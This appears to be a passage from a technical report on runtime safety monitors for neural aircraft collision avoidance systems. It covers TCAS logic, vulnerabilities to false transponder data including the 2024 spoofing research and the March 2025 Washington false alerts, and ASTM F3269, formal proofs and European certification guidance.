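TCAS, the rule-based collision avoidance system that large airliners already carry, measures the distance to an intruder by radio, without using either aircraft's satellite position. Because it also contains no neural network or ACAS X table, it looks like a good fallback for both a faulty network and a false broadcast, but it depends on the intruder to report its own altitude. In March 2025, airliners approaching Washington received TCAS instructions to descend because of an aircraft that nobody could see.

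### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity and alerts the crew if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance both fall below set thresholds. According to Katz and colleagues, it selects an advisory by first projecting a standard climb and a standard descent and picking the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach. It then projects each advisory in that direction and issues the weakest one that provides the required separation.

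In the earlier example, both aircraft are in level flight and will cross in twelve seconds, with the intruder 300 feet above. TCAS allows five seconds for the pilot to respond, which leaves seven. In that time, the ownship can move 136 feet vertically if it accelerates at a quarter of gravity to 1,500 feet per minute. A climb would leave 164 feet between the aircraft and a descent 436, so TCAS chooses to descend. If the required separation is 400 feet, "Do not climb" is insufficient because it would leave only 300, and the weakest sufficient advisory is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

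The real logic has many more rules, including ones for strengthening, weakening or reversing an advisory. TCAS issues no advisory if it is highly uncertain about an intruder's track, so a system that uses it as a fallback could get no advisory when the data are poor.

### How good a fallback it would be

Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and follow its advisories. The models used to test TCAS were based mainly on radar records of real traffic, so these figures are a poor guide to its performance with falsified data.

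When traffic data are accurate, ACAS Xa performs better than TCAS. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* found that its safety benefit is 16% to 24% greater when pilots follow their advisories. A network that closely copies the ACAS Xa table should keep most of this advantage, so a shield that switched to TCAS too readily could make the aircraft less safe.

TCAS would also be an incomplete monitor, because it tracks traffic and doesn't assess the network's advisory. It could issue its own alert if the network failed to. It would be less reliable if the network turned the ownship towards an intruder, because it projects straight paths. A turn of 1.5 degrees per second changes the ownship's heading by 30 degrees in 20 seconds, and during the turn TCAS would project a path the ownship wasn't flying.

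Many of the aircraft for which researchers have designed neural systems do not have to carry TCAS. A European Union (2025) rule requires TCAS or ACAS Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers, but exempts uncrewed aircraft. TCAS issues only vertical advisories, some of which are too steep for less agile aircraft. The versions of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft use lower climb and descent rates and also advise turns.

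### Measured range, reported altitude

TCAS finds an intruder by sending a radio signal that the intruder's transponder answers. It calculates the range from the time the reply takes. It estimates the direction with an antenna on the ownship, but much less accurately. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the specification allows direction errors of up to 27 degrees. At a range of 10,000 feet, that is about 4,500 feet to one side. TCAS takes the intruder's altitude from the transponder's reply, which uses the intruder's own altimeter, and doesn't measure it independently.

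ADS-B supplies a more precise position and reduces the number of interrogations on a crowded radio channel, but TCAS checks the broadcast data before relying on them. *TCAS II use of ADS-B surveillance data through hybrid surveillance* describes the procedure. When TCAS first detects an intruder, it interrogates the transponder and compares the result with the broadcast position. If the two agree, it uses the broadcast while the intruder is far away. Once the intruder becomes a near threat, TCAS returns to regular interrogation and bases its advisories on the replies.

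Switching from one source to the other has itself caused false advisories. A proposal from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, attributes them to jumps in the intruder's broadcast position. A later ICAO paper reports that a service bulletin and an airworthiness directive have introduced a fix.

The design determines which false data the interrogation can expose:

| False data | What interrogation adds | Does it expose the error? |
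|---|---|---|
| Wrong satellite position for either aircraft | A range that doesn't depend on satellites | Yes, if the error changes the range enough |
| Broadcast from an aircraft that does not exist | No reply | Yes |
| Wrong reading from the intruder's altimeter | The same wrong altitude | No |
| False signal that TCAS accepts as a transponder reply | A false measurement | No |

TCAS measures range directly, so it would give a neural system an independent source for range. Such a measurement would not have shared the satellite errors in Zongo and Wei's drone simulations, for example. For altitude, however, TCAS and a network that uses ADS-B normally depend on the same altimeter.

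### One wrong altitude, two aircraft

Suppose the intruder's altimeter in the example reads 600 feet too low. Its reply and its broadcast agree, so the check succeeds, and TCAS places the intruder 300 feet below the ownship instead of 300 feet above and advises a climb. If the intruder stays level, the aircraft pass 164 feet apart instead of 436. They avoid an NMAC only because the pilot responds slowly, since a pilot who responded at once would pass within 39 feet of the intruder.

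If the intruder also has TCAS, the two units coordinate. The aircraft whose transponder has the lower address chooses first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". The other must choose an advisory that complies. Coordination can correct the error or make it worse, depending on which aircraft has the false altitude and which chooses first.

| Who has the false altitude | Who chooses first | Result | Vertical separation |
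|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Either | Ownship descends, intruder climbs | 572 ft |
| Ownship only | Intruder | Intruder climbs, ownship may not climb | 436–572 ft |
| Ownship only | Ownship | Ownship climbs, intruder may not climb | 28–164 ft |
| Both | Either | Ownship climbs, intruder descends | 28 ft |

These figures follow from the simplified logic above and leave out later corrections such as reversals. The ranges exist because an aircraft that is not allowed to climb can either stay level or descend.

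If the intruder has accurate data and chooses a direction first, its message prevents the ownship from climbing. The message gives the ownship a second source of information, although the ownship never receives the intruder's true altitude. If the ownship chooses first, its error also restricts the intruder. A faulty altimeter on the intruder is worse, because the intruder's TCAS uses the same reading. Both units then calculate the same wrong geometry and send the aircraft towards each other.

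### False aircraft in the laboratory

TCAS had long been difficult to deceive because it measures distance. Researchers had proposed radio attacks, but every attempt to carry one out had failed. In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) reported the first successful attack. On a certified aircraft test system, they made false aircraft appear on a collision course, controlled what the traffic display showed and triggered advisories. They found that an attacker could do this from up to 4.2 km away.

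CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released a security advisory on the findings on 21 January 2025. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (CISA, 2025) covers versions up to 7.1 and lists two weaknesses. The first, rated 6.1 out of 10 for severity, allows false aircraft to appear and may trigger unwanted advisories. CISA knew of no mitigation for it. The second, rated 8.2, could stop TCAS from issuing advisories. Operators can remove this second weakness by upgrading to ACAS X or by bringing the transponder up to a newer standard, DO-181F.

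CISA considered both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory because they need very specific conditions, and it had received no reports of either in public use. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9310* (2025), a public record of the false-aircraft weakness, shows a June 2026 change to the US national database entry but still lists no mitigation.

Upgrading to ACAS X replaces the decision logic, but ACAS X can still get its traffic data by interrogating transponders. It averages over possible states, but this would not remove a false aircraft whose reported positions were consistent from one second to the next.

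### The alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after CISA's advisory, TCAS alerts disrupted approaches to Reagan National Airport for about three hours. Longo, Ratto and colleagues reconstructed the events from radio recordings and from the messages that aircraft broadcast during an advisory. Eight aircraft reported advisories, and three of them broke off their approaches. At least two others received only traffic warnings. In the broadcasts, the intruder appeared at an almost constant altitude, several hundred feet above aircraft flying at about 1,200 feet, and the advisories were to descend. Crews who looked for the intruder saw nothing, and controllers in the tower knew of no traffic there.

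At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment in the radio band that TCAS uses, despite an earlier FAA warning. The FAA's acting administrator, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*.

In an April letter based on FAA briefings, U.S. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025) reported ten advisories and three broken-off approaches during the first week of March. The FAA's radio spectrum analysis had traced the alerts to a Secret Service system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for a specific frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside the agreed limits.

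The Secret Service denied responsibility and said it had tested no drone systems in the Washington area on 1 March, Flying reported. In April, Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* described the investigation as still open. Neither the FAA nor the US accident investigators had published an official explanation when Longo, Ratto and colleagues wrote their paper.

They argue that the alerts were consistent with a deliberate attack. They showed that such an attack is possible in a controlled test with real transponders, where they reproduced the kind of false aircraft they believe was involved and made an aircraft seem 1.9 km closer than it was. The intruder's steady altitude suggests that TCAS was receiving signals it accepted as replies, but it doesn't show who sent them or whether the sender meant to deceive the aircraft. Counter-drone equipment could have sent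 them without being intended to affect TCAS.

Either explanation creates a problem for a shield that uses TCAS as its fallback, because the false data affected TCAS itself. A neural network that took its traffic only from ADS-B might have had accurate data and advised no action. A shield that gave TCAS automatic priority would have overruled the network and made the aircraft descend close to the ground. From 1,200 feet, a descent at 1,500 feet per minute reaches the ground in 48 seconds. ACAS X penalises descent advisories at low altitude, which would limit this harm.

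A missing ADS-B broadcast would not have been enough to reject the intruder, because some real aircraft don't send one. Ground radar was better evidence, but an onboard shield would need a fast, trustworthy link to use it. Longo, Ratto and colleagues propose locating the source of false signals from the messages that aircraft already broadcast during an advisory. In simulations, their method had a median error of 855 metres. Using two encounters from the Washington data, it narrowed the source's location to an area of about 4.3 square kilometres. Authorities could have had that result within an hour of the first alert, early enough to help later flights but not the first crews.

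The FAA still lacks a complete system for detecting such events. In September, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026), a report by the US government's audit office, found that the agency had not finished assessing the risks from spoofing and jamming and had no defined way to detect all radio threats in real time. In October, *FAA Explores New Interference Detection System* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA was looking for technology to identify and locate interference across US airspace.

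### Margins that grow with sensor error

TCAS bases its decisions on a single estimate of each aircraft's position. DAIDALUS, which NASA developed for uncrewed aircraft, can widen its margins when the data are less certain. It usually acts earlier than TCAS because it is designed to keep the ownship well clear of other traffic, not just to prevent a collision. It calculates which headings, speeds, altitudes and vertical rates would bring the aircraft too close together, and presents them as ranges to avoid.

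The tracking system supplies DAIDALUS with a standard deviation for each aircraft's position and velocity. DAIDALUS multiplies these by chosen factors and uses the results to enlarge the region that the intruder must not enter. In a simplified case, suppose the factor is 2 and the standard deviations are 100 feet and 5 feet per second. The position error adds 200 feet, and the velocity error adds 10 feet for every second of prediction, so the boundary 30 seconds ahead is 500 feet farther out. An intruder predicted to pass 400 feet outside the normal boundary at that time would count as a conflict.

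This protects against errors that the tracking system knows about. An ADS-B message reports its own accuracy, so a falsified one could combine a wrong position with a high reported accuracy, and the margin would hardly grow. Zongo and Wei's observation filter uses a fixed error limit, which a false message could not shrink in this way.

DAIDALUS would be a more natural monitor than TCAS, because a shield could compare the network's proposed heading or climb rate directly with the ranges DAIDALUS lists as ones to avoid. But none of the neural systems described above used DAIDALUS or TCAS as its fallback, so the studies give no figures for how often either would overrule a network, or how well it would recover if it took over partway through one of the network's manoeuvres.

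### When the network and the fallback disagree

Coordination also limits when a shield can safely switch between the network and TCAS. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude will meet in 20 seconds. The ownship's TCAS selects a descent and sends the intruder a message not to descend, so the intruder climbs. With a five-second delay and a vertical rate of 1,500 feet per minute, each aircraft moves 336 feet vertically, and they pass 672 feet apart. If the ownship stays level instead, they pass 336 feet apart. If it follows a network that advises a climb, both aircraft climb and collide.

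Before the TCAS message, the network's climb may have been as good as a descent. The message made the climb dangerous, and a network that doesn't receive the message can't account for it. The Überlingen collision was similar, with one crew descending on the controller's instruction and the other on its TCAS advisory. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes that version's improved logic for reversing an advisory when an intruder moves in the same vertical direction. A reversal still takes time to carry out, and a network that reversed its own advice in response could leave both aircraft moving in the same vertical direction again.

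One solution is to make the network follow the coordination message. ACAS X does this by adding a large penalty to the score of every incompatible advisory, and a network that outputs scores could use the same penalties. The networks of Christensen and colleagues don't learn the scores, so they would have no reliable second choice if the message ruled out their first. The component whose advisory the ownship flies must also send the ownship's coordination message. Otherwise, a TCAS unit running in the background could signal to the intruder that the ownship will descend when the network has not advised a descent.

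A simpler solution is to give TCAS full control from its first advisory until the encounter ends, with the network acting only before that advisory. This fits existing practice, since pilots must follow a TCAS advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction. It prevents the two systems from sending the ownship in different directions, but it also means the network cannot correct TCAS when TCAS is using false data.

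Coordination is more complicated for systems that advise turns than for those that advise only climbs and descents. With vertical advisories, one aircraft should always go up and the other down. With turns, two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn left or both turn right, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best combination is less clear, so ACAS Xu uses a separate optimised table to choose its coordination message. A shield for a network that advises turns would need a comparable rule for both the network and the fallback. TCAS has no such rule because it issues only vertical advisories.

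## What aviation standards require of an override

Before a neural collision avoidance system can enter service, an aviation authority must accept the evidence that it is safe. That evidence normally comes from the design process, in which engineers trace each piece of software to a written requirement and test it. They cannot trace a trained network's weights this way. The standards organisation ASTM International offers another way to provide this evidence in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. ASTM lists this second edition as active. It is written for uncrewed aircraft but may also suit parts of crewed ones.

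### Trusted parts around an untrusted one

F3269 calls the network a "complex function", its term for any component not developed to accepted aerospace standards. The standard surrounds the network with an input manager that checks incoming data, a monitor that checks whether the aircraft is heading for danger, a switch that connects one source of commands to the aircraft, and one or more recovery functions as the fallback.

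The designer must develop these four, but not the network itself, to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. The level depends on how much harm the network could cause, so it would be high for an airliner's collision avoidance. Networks have not reached such levels on their own. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have fitted machine learning into the conventional process only up to level C, the middle of five, and only for a few uses such as reading runway signs.

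The designer must also work out where the shield can be relied on. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the sets of states in which each fallback is proven to work, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor is proven to detect trouble, the coverage is

coverage = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

The aircraft may use the system only in states where some monitor and some fallback both work. This would exclude the unresolvable states in the ACAS X table, where no available advisory passed the safety check. The rule is hard to follow in traffic because an intruder's manoeuvre can put the ownship in one of these states.

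The coverage contains two limits. Crossing the outer limit means the system has failed, and for collision avoidance that limit would be the NMAC distance. Crossing the inner limit triggers the fallback, and the designer must set this limit early enough to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and the fallback is to accelerate upward at a quarter of gravity until climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. Gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds. The pilot may need five seconds to respond, and a monitor that checks once a second may detect the danger a second late. The fallback must therefore trigger at least 11.6 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally, and earlier if the sensors add a delay.

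F3269 also has rules for the handover. Switching must not cause a harmful jolt, the fallback's output must be ready when it is selected, and the aircraft must have exactly one source of commands at all times. The last rule suits a Simplex switch better than a filter like Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, although ASTM expects users to tailor the architecture. F3269 recommends, but does not require, that the designer prevent rapid switching back and forth, keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, and not use a monitor to make up for a badly designed network.

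### Assured data can still be false

The monitor and fallback may use only "assured" data. The input manager can also accept unassured data, but must first check it for faults such as impossible values and damaged messages. It must then test all data, assured or not, for what F3269 calls dynamic consistency, by comparing independently measured variables using a known model of how they should behave. The first edition, from 2017, required less, at least in its definitions. It defined the input manager only as a function or device that combined sensor data and monitored the state of the sensors, according to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions.

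"Assured" describes the evidence behind a component or data source, not the truth of a particular reading. A satellite receiver developed to the highest assurance level will still report a false position if it receives a false signal.

The consistency check is the standard's best defence, but how much it protects depends on how an assessor reads it. The phrase "independently measured" suggests a second source, yet the standard does not require the monitor to use different sensors from the network. Redundant sensors "may" vote, and multiple monitors "may" use different methods and inputs. The standard's examples of bad data are mostly faults, such as a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees.

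The false altitude in the earlier example of two crossing aircraft would pass checks for faults like these. It is also steady from one second to the next, as expected in level flight, so a shield with no second source of altitude data would approve the climb.

### A taxiing demonstration and a proof of the switch

In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues built a demonstration around the first edition of F3269. A neural network guided an aircraft along a taxiway while several kinds of monitor checked its operation, and the team generated some of the critical components from formal specifications. The shield kept the aircraft safe when the network had defects. The demonstration covered only one system, and the hazard was leaving the taxiway, so there was no intruder to track.

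NASA researchers took up the switching logic in 2024. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover called PVS to show that a Simplex system is always safe if its designers can prove three things:

1. At the start, the aircraft is safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback could take over.
2. Whatever the network does between two checks, the aircraft stays safe, and if the second check fails, the fallback can still take over.
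3. From any state in which it might take over, the fallback keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it runs.

The first and third statements don't depend on the network, and the second needs only limits on what the network can do, such as a top speed. Another rule lets the fallback return control only when the monitor's condition for trusting the network holds again. The team also has a rule for proving that at least one run of the fallback brings the system back to that condition, which is weaker than proving that every run will.

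One of their examples is a drone that meets another head-on along a street. The fallback keeps flying forward while accelerating sideways, and the drones must stay more than a distance D apart in at least one of the two directions. If V is the top speed of each drone, A the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between checks, the network may stay in control while

gap > D + 2V · (τ + √(2D/A))

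The square root is the time needed to move aside by D. With D at 100 m, V at 20 m/s and A at 2 m/s², that takes 10 seconds. If the monitor checks once a second, the fallback must take over at 540 m. Checking ten times a second reduces this to 504 m. The proof also requires τ, the time between checks, to be less than 10 seconds here, so it sets a minimum sampling rate as well as a switching distance.

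The proof assumes the measured gap is exact. Suppose false data make the other drone seem 150 m farther away than it is. The monitor then switches at a true gap of 390 m, and by the time the gap is 100 m, the monitored drone has moved aside by only about 53 m.

A second example, in which one drone follows another, shows why proofs need to be read as carefully as software. The switching distance printed in the paper gets shorter as the checks become less frequent, when it should get longer. If the following drone is closing at 10 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and is checked once a second, it can close 35 m before it matches the leader's speed, but the printed formula gives only 24 m. This is probably a misprint, since the team published the computer-checked version separately, but an engineer who copied the printed formula would build an unsafe monitor.

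### How an override can cause a loss

A proof of the switch covers only the hazards specified in it, so analysts use hazard analysis to look for others. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a widely used method, starts with a diagram of which components command which others and what information each receives. For every command, analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, given when it should not be, given too early or too late, or ended at the wrong time. They then look for causes anywhere in the diagram, including cases where every component works as designed.

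Applied to the command "switch to the fallback", the method leads to problems met in earlier sections:

| Unsafe override | Possible cause | Provision in F3269 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The monitor and network share a false reading | Consistency checks are mandatory, separate sensors are not |
| Given when not needed | A false reading makes a good advisory look dangerous | An acceptable false-alarm rate is recommended |
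| Too late | The trigger ignores a sensor, computing or pilot delay | The designer must quantify and address every delay |
| Unsafe at the moment of handover | The fallback starts partway through a turn it did not plan for | The designer must prevent harmful transients |
| Ended too soon | The network regains control and repeats the bad advisory | Preventing frequent switching is recommended |

The first row is a common-cause failure, the hardest kind to find by testing components one at a time. It appears in the diagram as a single line feeding two boxes.

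In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) used a diagram of this kind to work out how a neural controller with a safety filter might satisfy the US military's airworthiness criteria. They classed every function in the design as safety-critical except monitoring of the data recorder, so the network remained safety-critical even with the filter. They found two criteria that a complex network could hardly meet by direct verification. One requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazardous events, and the other requires a plan to verify all of the system's functions.

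For both criteria, the proposed argument rests on the filter. Every command passes through it, it releases only commands that satisfy the safety constraints, and meeting those constraints at one step means that they can be met at the next. The applicant would have to support this with evidence that the constraints are right, that the models of the vehicle and its disturbances are good enough, and that the delays are known. For the first criterion, the argument covers only hazards that the constraints rule out. For example, a filter that enforces a geofence does not show that the network will avoid traffic.

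### Europe's guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) focuses mainly on how the network is developed. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets objectives for how applicants choose data, train a model and verify it. If the evidence from development leaves some risk, an applicant can supplement it by monitoring the network's output in operation and switching to a conventional backup. Christensen and colleagues regard a Safety Net's built-in correction as more than EASA requires.

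Issue 02 covers systems that assist people and systems that share tasks with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, as well as advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. The drone separation policies described earlier combine the two, so they fit this draft much better than they fit Issue 02. EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "proposed" in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators.

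The same paper lists questions that regulators should ask applicants. Several concern monitoring after a system enters service, such as how the operator will notice declining performance, changes in the data or cyber threats. Such monitoring works over weeks or months and cannot replace a monitor that must reject an advisory within a second. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. That warning is relevant to the Safety Net's operating concept, which relies on the pilot to judge whether an advisory is safe.

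None of this guidance is yet a rule. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It is basing this rulemaking on the older Issue 02. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

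### The case for certifying a Safety Net

Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net, which stores the table's answer wherever the network gets it wrong, meets several of Issue 02's objectives by construction. Objective LM-04 requires a numerical bound on how much worse a model may perform on inputs outside its training data. Statistical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. With a Safety Net, engineers have compared the network with the table at every input on the grid and corrected every error, so the gap is zero. Objectives LM-10 and IMP-11 require verification against requirements, first of the trained model and then of the version installed in the system. If the requirement is to match the table, the same comparison covers every case.

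Proposed Issue 03 splits the first objective into two parts. The Safety Net satisfies the part that requires verification after training. The other part requires a bound in advance, and the statistical bounds for it are as loose as before.

The argument is strong, but only for agreement with the table. The team counts Objective LM-12, which concerns stability, as met because the comparison covers every point, including edge cases. But a correct answer at each point does not show that neighbouring points have similar answers. Where the table changes from a left turn to a right turn, a small sensor error can still reverse the advisory.

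The objectives leave a larger gap for corrupted input. Objective LM-13 requires robustness in adverse conditions. Christensen and colleagues respond that range checks will catch any state outside the grid, and that the surrounding system must then handle it. However, a false state inside the grid would pass those checks. The objectives they list for the Safety Net concern the model and its installed version, so meeting all of them would not show that the intruder's reported altitude was correct. That question falls under the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system.

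### No known approval

No authority appears to have approved a neural collision avoidance system on the basis of a runtime monitor. The FAA set out its general approach in a July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. The agency favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and treats systems that have finished learning differently from those that continue to learn in service. Christensen and colleagues group the roadmap with EASA's paper as initial guidance.

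A joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard for developing machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming. Christophe Gabreau and colleagues had already used the draft's objectives in 2022 to set out a full certification argument for an ACAS Xu network with a Safety Net.

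The first European approvals may well be for simpler functions. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) named runway overrun alerting as a likely first application, followed by traffic detection. A traffic detector finds the other aircraft but does not choose the manoeuvre. A camera-based detector could also give a monitor an independent source for the intruder's position.
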